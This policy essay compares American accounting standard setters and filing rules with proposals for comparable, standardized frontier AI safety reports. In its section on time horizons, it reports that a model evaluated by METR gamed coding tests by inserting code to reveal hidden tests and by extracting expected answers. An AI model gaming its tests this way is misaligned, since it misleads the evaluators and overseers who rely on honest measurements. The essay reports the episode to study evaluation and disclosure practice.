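# Independent accounting standard setters and machine-readable filings as models for comparable AI safety reports

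## How accounting standards are set, and what an AI safety report is

An accounting standard is a rule on how a company must measure and present an item in its published accounts, such as its sales or debts. In the United States, a private non-profit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes these rules, known together as generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Publicly traded companies must follow them and also label the figures in their filings with machine-readable tags. An investor can therefore pull the revenue of thousands of companies into a spreadsheet with some confidence that "revenue" means roughly the same thing for each company.

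Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety reports that describe what dangerous things a model can do, how the company tested for them and which safeguards it put in place. The reports follow no common rules and share no data format. Several people have proposed accounting as an example to follow. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, calls the accounting system "an obvious referent for AI assurance". In *One Year Later* (2025), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly wants AI companies to converge on "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". How far the analogy holds depends on what the accounting system consists of, and it includes more than accounting standards.

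### One number, from statute to reader

Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription and collects $36 million on the first day of its financial year. Under FASB's standard on contracts with customers, a company records revenue as it delivers the service. For an ordinary subscription, it would record $12 million in revenue that year and show the other $24 million on its year-end balance sheet as a liability, because it still owes its customers two years of service.

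The rule's force comes from Congress, which used the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the power to prescribe how companies prepare their accounts and what the statements contain. The SEC has mostly left accounting methods to private bodies. In December 1973 it announced that it would treat FASB's standards as authoritative. Such a decision is called recognition, and without it FASB's view of subscriptions would only be advice. The SEC (2003) renewed the decision in a policy statement and told companies to keep following the standards "unless the Commission directs otherwise".

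The company, which accountants call the preparer, then applies the rule, which takes judgment. If the customer also receives software that it can run on its own machines, more of the revenue may belong in the first year. Managers certify the result, and an outside audit firm checks whether the accounts follow GAAP. The company files its annual report with the SEC, tagging the $12 million in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). The tag comes from the taxonomy, the official dictionary that FASB maintains and the SEC accepts. If the company had booked all $36 million in the first year, the SEC could have made it correct the accounts and taken it to court.

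Readers also help check companies' accounts. O'Reilly notes that investors use the accounts to decide whether to buy a share or bet against it, and that banks came to ask for the same standardized accounts before lending. He suspects that this kind of scrutiny would work better than a central auditing agency for overseeing AI companies. This is a guess, and it assumes that readers have money at stake in the reports' accuracy. Some readers of safety reports do, such as insurers and large customers, but many of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no investment in the company that made it.

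### Two committees, then a board

Until 1973 the accounting profession wrote accounting rules itself, through part-time committees of its association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The first, the Committee on Accounting Procedure, dated from the late 1930s. Critics complained that it left companies too many acceptable ways to account for the same thing. Zeff (2001), in *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program*, attributes part of the problem to strong philosophical differences among several of the eight largest audit firms.

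Its successor, the Accounting Principles Board, started in 1959 with a more ambitious plan. Researchers would work out the basic concepts, and the board would base its rules on them. In 1962 the researchers delivered a set of broad principles, which the board found "too radically different" from existing practice to accept, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board*. After three years without results, the board went back to settling issues one at a time, as the old committee had done. The membership had hardly changed either. Each of the eight big firms had a seat, and issuing an opinion required the votes of two-thirds of the board's 18 to 21 members.

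A boom in share issues and mergers in the late 1960s led to a wave of criticism of the board. In 1971 the Institute asked a group of seven, led by Francis Wheat, a lawyer and former SEC commissioner, how to "attain better results faster". In *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards*, Wheat, Biegler and colleagues (1972) listed four faults in the board. Members served unpaid while keeping their jobs, so they could not work continuously on urgent problems, and outsiders could doubt that they were free from client pressure. All of them had to be certified accountants, which limited the board's range of skills, and its research lacked steady direction. The group proposed a board of seven salaried, full-time members with no other business affiliations, chosen by the trustees of a separate foundation. The Institute's council adopted the plan in May 1972 (Journal of Accountancy, *Francis M.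 Wheat, 1921–2000*, 2000), and FASB replaced the old board in 1973.

Only the first of the four faults concerns independence. The others concern capacity, and even an entirely honest board could have had them. The history also bears on O'Reilly's expectation that the AI auditing community will found the body that writes AI standards. Auditors did in a sense found FASB, since their association commissioned the Wheat report and carried out its recommendations, but boards made up mostly of working auditors failed twice.

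### What the statute requires

For almost three decades the arrangement rested on the SEC's own policy. Then Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), allows the SEC to recognize the principles of a standard-setting body that meets five conditions:

- It is a private entity.
- It has a board of trustees serving the public interest, and most of the trustees have no tie to a registered audit firm and had none in the two years before they took office.
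- Its money comes from a fee on public companies, under a formula in the Act.
- It has procedures for considering promptly, by majority vote, the changes that new accounting issues and business practices make necessary.
- In adopting principles, it considers the need to keep standards current and the extent to which convergence with international standards is necessary or appropriate.

The SEC must also find that the body can make financial reporting more accurate and effective and improve investor protection. The body has to publish an annual report that includes its own audited accounts.

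The independence condition covers only the ties between auditors and the trustees, who appoint the standard-writing board. None of the five conditions limits how many trustees may come from the companies that have to follow the rules. The emphasis on auditors is understandable, since Congress was writing just after an auditing scandal, and the SEC had already dealt with companies' influence by other means. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* describes how the SEC's chairman threatened in 1996 to withdraw recognition over proposals that the SEC saw as an attempt by company finance executives to control the trustees. An AI law that copied the statutory test, with "evaluator" in place of "audit firm", would prevent evaluators from holding a majority of the trustees' seats but would not prevent developers from doing so.

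The SEC can also revoke its recognition of a standard setter. The Act provides that the SEC "may" recognize a body, sets no limit on how many it recognizes, and leaves the SEC free to write accounting standards itself. In practice the SEC defers to FASB, and it described the times it had not accepted a FASB standard as rare.

### The international boards

Most other countries use IFRS Accounting Standards, written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London. Its parent, the IFRS Foundation, is a private non-profit, and no single regulator backs it as the SEC backs FASB. An IASB standard is not binding until a country adopts it, and countries do this in different ways. The European Union has required IFRS in the consolidated accounts of listed companies since 2005, but each new standard applies there only after the European Commission endorses it. Japan lets companies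 choose whether to use IFRS. The United States keeps its own companies on GAAP but accepts IFRS accounts from foreign ones.

In 2021 the IFRS Foundation announced a sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for reporting on matters such as climate risk. It issued its first two standards in 2023, and each country decides whether to adopt them, as with the accounting standards. The ISSB may be a closer precedent for AI than the accounting board, because much of what it asks companies to report is narrative, forward-looking and hard to measure, unlike a revenue figure.

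### Four jobs that people confuse

In finance, "standards" can mean rules for the company or rules for the auditor, and even careful writers switch between the two meanings. NTIA's chapter begins its description of the financial sector with a body that tells auditors how to assess a company's disclosures, and only later separates accounting standards from auditing standards. Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026), an article by a law firm, correctly calls AS 6101 an auditing standard, then calls it an accounting standard in the next paragraph.

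If the rules don't make clear whether companies should spread the $36 million from the subscription over three years, FASB, which writes the accounting standards, is responsible for clarifying them. FASB does not inspect or punish anyone. A company's audit firm, a private business that the company pays, checks whether the company followed the rule. If the firm approved the accounts without looking at the contract, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can discipline the firm. If the company misstated its revenue, the SEC takes action against the company.

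The PCAOB causes most of the confusion because it both sets standards and enforces them. Sarbanes-Oxley created it as a non-profit under the SEC, and made it unlawful for a firm to audit a public company without registering with it. The PCAOB writes the standards for how auditors work, inspects their firms and imposes sanctions on them. The law requires it to have five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be, or have been, certified accountants. It regulates only auditors, so it doesn't set the accounting rules that companies follow, such as how a software company counts its subscriptions.

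Another model from finance is the self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is the usual example.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

AI developers publish two main kinds of safety document. One is the safety framework, a company's policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It typically covers a few areas of severe harm, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, defines a dangerous level of capability in each, and commits the company to certain measures if a model reaches that level. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company can revise its own framework.

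A system card is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Google generally calls it a "model card". Some cards are well over a hundred pages long.

The system card is the closest thing AI has to a set of accounts, but the framework has no real equivalent in accounting. It is as if each company wrote its own standard for revenue and then reported under it. When a company concludes in a system card that its model stays below a dangerous threshold, it has usually defined the threshold, chosen and run the test, and interpreted the score itself.

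| Link in the chain | US company accounts | AI safety reports, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report | Securities laws | A few laws, such as California's of 2025; otherwise voluntary |
| Rules on content | FASB's standards, which the SEC recognizes | Outlines in some laws; each developer decides the detail |
| Outside check | Compulsory audit by a registered firm | Outside testing, mostly by agreement with the developer |
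| Supervision of the checkers | PCAOB | No equivalent |
| Filing and format | SEC database, with tags | Mostly the developer's website, no common tags |
| Enforcement | SEC | Only where a law applies |

Governments are working on the items in the first and last rows. Australia announced on November 10, 2026 that it would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce these requirements. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet.

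The industry may fill the middle rows itself. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the body would have that name and be modeled on FINRA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the companies are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. According to 李's Chinese-language summary of that story, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, support third-party testing before release, and set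 qualifications for auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. If it did, one industry-controlled body would do parts of at least three of the four jobs that American accounting divides among FASB, the audit firms, the PCAOB and the SEC.

The public debate has mostly been about checking and enforcement. NTIA's list of commenters' ideas for what to borrow from finance includes oversight boards for AI auditors, yearly audits of companies' internal risk controls and a federal regulator, but no counterpart to FASB. One of the commenters NTIA quotes most is PwC, an audit firm that called financial reporting the "gold standard" and would presumably sell some of the audits. Auditors need a rule to audit against. Without one, an audit can confirm that a developer ran the tests it describes, but can do little to show whether those were the right tests to run.

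Writing that rule may be the hard part. O'Reilly observes that the accountants of the 1930s standardized practices that businesses had developed over centuries. AI developers have had only a few years to develop comparable practices. His own group, the AI Disclosures Project, spent a year looking for a standard language for AI disclosures and conceded that it "didn't get very far initially", because the technology was so new. It has since turned to the logs and monitoring dashboards that AI companies already keep for their own use, which regulators and outside auditors could start from.

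## What cannot be compared in today's AI safety reports

Safety reports from two AI developers can differ for good reasons. One model may score higher than another on a hacking test because it is better at hacking, which readers want to know. But if it scores higher because its developer allowed it four attempts instead of one, readers mistake a difference in testing for a difference in ability. Judging whether the reports need a common standard therefore means comparing two statements about the same risk, finding the cause of the gap between them, and asking whether a reporting rule could remove that cause. The gap should also be large enough to change a reader's decision, since rules cost money to write and follow.

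### Counting the gaps

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, measured how much AI documentation varies. They read what developers had published about five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5), along with 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 section names, or about nine for every document. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and the license under eight.

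Inconsistent headings are probably the easiest problem to fix, because software can treat "Uses" and "Intended use" as the same heading. Missing content is harder to fix. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Many of these models are far less capable than the most advanced ones, though, and some developers may have had little to report on safety.

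The researchers then scored 50 models out of 100 points. Safety evaluation counts for 25 points, critical risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks for 20, and training data for 15. The text describes 23 subsections under eight headings, but the published scoring table lists 36. For each subsection, a program searches the web for public documentation. Three language models each label the subsection as detailed, mentioned or absent based on the results, and the majority label determines the score. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

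The 50 models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these subsections is worth four points per model, so the losses were 74%, 62% and 58% of the possible 200. The ranking depends partly on the weights. Red-teaming results, which come from experts attacking a model to find its weaknesses, are worth only one point, so the 50 models could lose at most 50 points on them. The paper also reports no check of the language models' votes against human graders, and "absent" may sometimes mean that the search missed something.

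Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before, and scores ran from 14 to 95. It's hard to say how much of the fall reflects the companies' behavior, because the index's team had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. When an accounting rule changes, companies often restate the previous year's figures under the new rule so that readers can still see the trend, but the team did not restate the 2024 scores. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

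The measures also give conflicting results. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the top providers, with about 80% of the available points, while the Stanford index gave it 14 out of 100, tied for last place. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades what companies do as well as what they disclose, gave xAI an F. The three projects measure different things, so all could be right, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture of how xAI compares.

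*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 102,000 individual test results covering 5,816 models. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's output or its "temperature", which controls how random the output is. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the minimum settings on average, and the developers gave none. The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented, with a median of 10.7% of a 28-field form complete.

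The missing settings may explain some of the conflicting scores. More than one organization reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and standard testing tools, so a setting that a developer gave only in a long PDF may count as missing. The figures would then overstate how often developers leave settings out, but a computer still could not easily find the ones given only in PDFs.

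### One model, three time horizons

Missing settings matter most when they change the result. In June METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day, and records how often it finishes each one. METR uses these rates to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time.

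GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same test harness, meaning the software, tools and settings through which an evaluator runs a model. In some tasks it slipped code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and it published the result of each choice:

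| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, yet the highest, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

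All three are defensible. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it has shown a skill that a hacker would find useful. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice but leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same scoring rule might still get different results.

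METR published all three versions of the number, so readers can see how uncertain it is. Suppose instead that two developers each published one number, and one counted cheating as failure while the other counted it as success. If neither disclosed its choice, their models could appear 24 times apart even if they performed identically. People complained that the accounting profession's first committee left companies the same kind of freedom.

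### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but the choice of harness can affect any test in which a model acts over many steps, including hacking tests.

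With the "Standard" harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the "Provider Adapter" harness, its private reasoning also carries over between requests, and the software condenses the history when it grows long. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At "high" effort, the model scores 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At "none", it still scores 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

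ARC Prize argues that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard one shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but news coverage sometimes omits the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol.

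Other comparisons might be less reliable. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with Strands' own harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it's right, the harness accounts for most of the gap between Opus 5's leaderboard score and a perfect score.

### Two developers on cyberattacks

Reports on dangerous capabilities have the same problems. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the summary states that the model meets or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published scores on named benchmarks, which the software developer Simon Willison relays: 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym, and 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. A reader who wants to know which model would make the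 more capable attacker cannot line up the following:

- Anthropic's summary relies on an internal set of tests, while OpenAI's scores come from named benchmarks.
- Anthropic measures Opus 5.5 against its own earlier models. The baseline for Astra is another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 30.3% on ExploitGym.
- OpenAI's SRE-Bench score allows four attempts. A model with only one attempt would tend to score lower even if it were equally good.
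- Anthropic concludes that it sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". No common scale connects that judgment to a score of 42.4%, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have said the same of Astra.

Using the same benchmark makes scores only a little more comparable. Google reports 54.8% on ExploitGym for its Gemini 4 Carbon, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), a Japanese-language newsletter. That is 12 points above OpenAI's Astra, but on ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness changed Astra's best score by 37 points. Unless Google and OpenAI used similar harnesses and allowed similar numbers of attempts, the 12-point gap may not reflect any difference between the models.

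Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of an earlier Anthropic card, found similar limitations in the OpenAI and Google cards it examined.

### What a reporting rule could fix

AI safety reports are hard to compare because they omit facts, use different methods and definitions, and cover models that really do differ. A reporting standard could do a lot about some of these causes and little about others.

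Omitted facts are the easiest problem to fix. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on three models from the spring of 2025. All three developers had used a version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no intervals. A rule could require both. When details are too dangerous to publish, a developer could have an outside party confirm that it had done the work.

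Disclosing differences in method isn't enough to make results comparable. OpenAI gave its models a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI's report stated which format it had used, but not how that choice might affect the score. A rule could require such an explanation, but readers still wouldn't have known what o3 would score on the harder version. To give readers comparable scores, a standard has to specify at least one common setup and let developers report their preferred one next to it, as ARC Prize does. The extra run need not be a heavy burden for a frontier developer, since Astra's cost about $26,000.

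A reporting standard could resolve only some of the differences between companies' definitions. For the risk that AI will speed up AI research, Anthropic considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet it. A standard could settle how to measure the pace of development, so that both companies report the same quantity. But setting a threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and accounting boards have never had to make a decision like that. A standard also can't supply missing thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative ones.

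A standard does not need to remove real differences between models, but a badly written one could hide them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to cheat, for example, is important information about the model. If a rule required every developer to count cheating as failure and publish a single number, time horizons would be easier to compare, but the number would not show the cheating.

### The case for waiting

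Some of the same evidence supports waiting. If a rule from 2025 had made time horizons compulsory, developers would now have to publish a number that METR itself doesn't trust for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem with harnesses. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long history. With the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but a compulsory generic harness could make every model look weaker than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety report.

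Mamirov and colleagues share part of this worry. They favor a core of 20 to 30 required fields but warn that pushing for one global standard now could lead to stagnation or a lowest common denominator.

The best reply is to standardize what developers must disclose about a test and leave the choice of test open. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the voluntary checklist that Reed and colleagues applied, does this. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the scoring method, the model version and the uncertainty in the results, but none requires a particular benchmark. Under a similar rule on cheating, developers would say how they scored it and how much the result depends on that choice. METR's post already includes this information, and the rule would still make sense after METR had replaced its tasks. Waiting also has a downside, since the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread while no rule required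 anyone to name the harness.

Although this reply gives up some comparability, I think it is mostly right, because a common setup can become outdated. Lists of required disclosures become outdated too. In June, Reuel and colleagues treated temperature as one of the minimum settings for rerunning a test. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), told developers to leave that setting out. A reporting rule would need a way to mark a field as not applicable, and a body that meets often enough to remove the field.

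## Choosing between a standard setter, a self-regulator and an agency

The body that writes reporting rules for AI developers could be a private standard setter like FASB, a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, or a federal agency. American finance uses all of these, plus the PCAOB, the auditors' regulator. They differ on five points:

| | FASB | FINRA | PCAOB | Federal agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
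| Who writes the rules? | Its board | FINRA, with SEC approval | PCAOB, with SEC approval | The agency |
| Who inspects? | Private audit firms | FINRA | PCAOB | The agency |
| Who punishes? | SEC | FINRA, subject to SEC review | PCAOB, subject to SEC review | The agency or the courts |
| Who pays? | Public companies, through a fee | Member firms | Public companies and brokers, through fees | Taxpayers or the regulated companies |
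| Who can remove the leaders? | Trustees of its parent foundation | FINRA's board, or the SEC for misconduct | SEC | In most cases, the president |

FINRA has the broadest powers of the three private bodies. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's jobs as writing and enforcing rules for Wall Street, watching for market manipulation, licensing professionals and resolving disputes. FINRA can do this because federal law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to close that business.

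The PCAOB is also private, but that has not protected its leaders from politics. Congress originally let the SEC remove PCAOB members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. On January 30, 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced new PCAOB officials. Jacobin's *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) calls them Trump loyalists and former executives of companies they will oversee. Jacobin is a left-wing magazine and its description is hostile, but nobody disputes that the SEC can replace the PCAOB's leaders this way. The SEC has no such power over FASB's members.

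### The 2026 proposals

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, started this year's debate in July with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body modeled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the body's board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

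Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Accounts differ on who would oversee the body. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, names the SEC, while the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis writes that it would report to a Treasury official. The SEC has decades of experience supervising self-regulators, which the Treasury lacks.

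Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers an agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency would have the power to block a model's release from the first day. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers a more detailed version, in which a regulator sets minimum safety standards that can never fall below a level already set. If a threat develops faster than the standards, the government can use emergency powers, subject to prompt court review.

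The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning, grew out of the failed federal version of Hassabis's idea. Stan writes that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it publicly, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies' target is early 2027, and as of December 4, 2026, they had not announced a launch, a membership list or any enforcement powers.

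SAFA would do a similar range of jobs to FINRA, but no law would require developers to join it, as brokers are required to join FINRA. A developer that disliked a SAFA ruling could leave and keep selling its models. The threat of bad publicity might stop it from leaving, but FINRA has never had to rely on that threat alone.

The voluntary White House accord of September 29, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, creates no new body. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies and the administration agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore be hired a month before the standards are in place. If each company writes its own standards, audits could confirm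 that OpenAI and Google each met their own without making the two companies any easier to compare.

The proposed FRONTIER Act mainly covers inspection, which it would assign to licensed verification organizations. Some states have already moved in this direction. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes an Illinois law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices and a Connecticut pilot program for state-approved verifiers. Licensing lets a government remove a bad inspector without directing the inspector's daily work.

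An older proposal, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), argues for a board that would develop auditing methods and standards and update them as AI changes. This board would be more like the PCAOB than FASB. It could tell an auditor how to verify a developer's score on a hacking test, but someone else would have to decide whether the developer must report how many attempts the model had.

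| Proposal | Writes the rules | Inspects or tests | Punishes | Pays | Oversees the leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis's body | The new body | The new body | The government, once review is a condition of release | Mostly industry | Federal government |
| Treasury plan | The new body | The new body | Unclear | Presumably industry | SEC or Treasury |
| SAFA | SAFA | Undecided | Unclear | Presumably the companies | No government body |
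| White House accord | Apparently each company | An auditor the company hires | Nobody | Each company | Its own board |
| Gadinis's model | An independent board | Separate auditors | In accounting, regulators | Industry, through a foundation | Trustees, whom regulators approve |

Only Gadinis's approach separates writing the rules from testing the AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends a similar split, partly because a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. A board that only wrote reporting rules would not need access to any model, so it could start work before anyone had solved the security problem and hire people who would never get a security clearance.

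### Gadinis's case for a private board

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes from *Trump v. Slaughter* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. In that case, decided in June, the Supreme Court overruled a precedent from the 1930s and held that the president can fire a federal trade commissioner over policy, despite a law that limits such removals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet agency for AI, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury has its FINRA plan. Under each proposal, the president could fire the person in charge at will.

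He then argues that companies have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. They publish safety frameworks and system cards, and outsiders test some models before release. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses since 2019, and in one it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He says the European Union copied the companies' regime "almost intact" in its AI Act. That seems too generous to the companies, since the Act also bans some uses of AI and lets regulators fine violators.

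According to Gadinis, companies can't supply an independent check that they followed their own procedures. He points to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive and failed. California has begun registering inspectors, but they have no common standard to inspect against. The missing pieces are therefore a written standard that developers must meet and auditors who verify that they did.

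His solution comes from the history of the international accounting board. Accountants' professional bodies founded its predecessor in London in 1973, and for about 25 years it was "a club". Then the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The new board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over the choice of the foundation's trustees, who appoint the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

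Other events of 2026 support his worry about political control. In February, according to Wilf-Townsend, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and a federal court blocked the move. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them. Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern. The government may have had good reasons, but it acted without published standards, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

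But the president could also influence standards under the accounting model. FASB's standards depend on the SEC's recognition, and if Gadinis reads *Slaughter* correctly, the president can fire SEC commissioners. A president who disliked a FASB rule could pressure the SEC to override it or to recognize another body.

A private board does provide some distance from the government. The president can't fire its members, and an SEC that wanted to replace one of its rules would normally have to propose a substitute in public and defend it in court, which is slower and more visible than a phone call to an agency head. Wilf-Townsend makes a similar case for private auditors. He thinks partial independence is worth having, but that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, since the public needs some control over an industry this important.

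One part of Gadinis's history also weakens his argument. The accountants' club reformed because it wanted the SEC to recognize its standards. If the SEC had lacked the power to do so, the club would have had much less reason to give up its members' ties to firms. Nobody in Washington is currently offering SAFA recognition in return for independence.

### A standard that no regulator recognizes

FASB operated without recognition for only part of 1973, so its history is little evidence of whether an unrecognized standard can work. Even then, the accounting profession's ethics rules barred members from certifying accounts that departed from the designated body's principles, so a company that ignored FASB risked a bad audit report. AI has no comparable profession, although SAFA's plan to certify auditors could be the start of one.

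Customers and insurers could also make a standard binding by writing it into contracts. A bank that buys access to a model could insist on a report that follows the standard, and an insurer could charge more if there is no such report. This should work best for risks that fall on the customer, such as a model leaking the bank's data. It would probably work less well for biological attacks, because most of the victims would not have signed such a contract.

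Courts are another possibility. Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, notes that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such lawsuits proceed. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until 2025, uses this to argue against letting the industry regulate itself. These laws could also give a private standard legal weight. A plaintiff in a negligence case could cite a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a developer that falsely claimed to follow it could face a deception case. But these cases usually come after someone has been hurt, and a judgment can take years.

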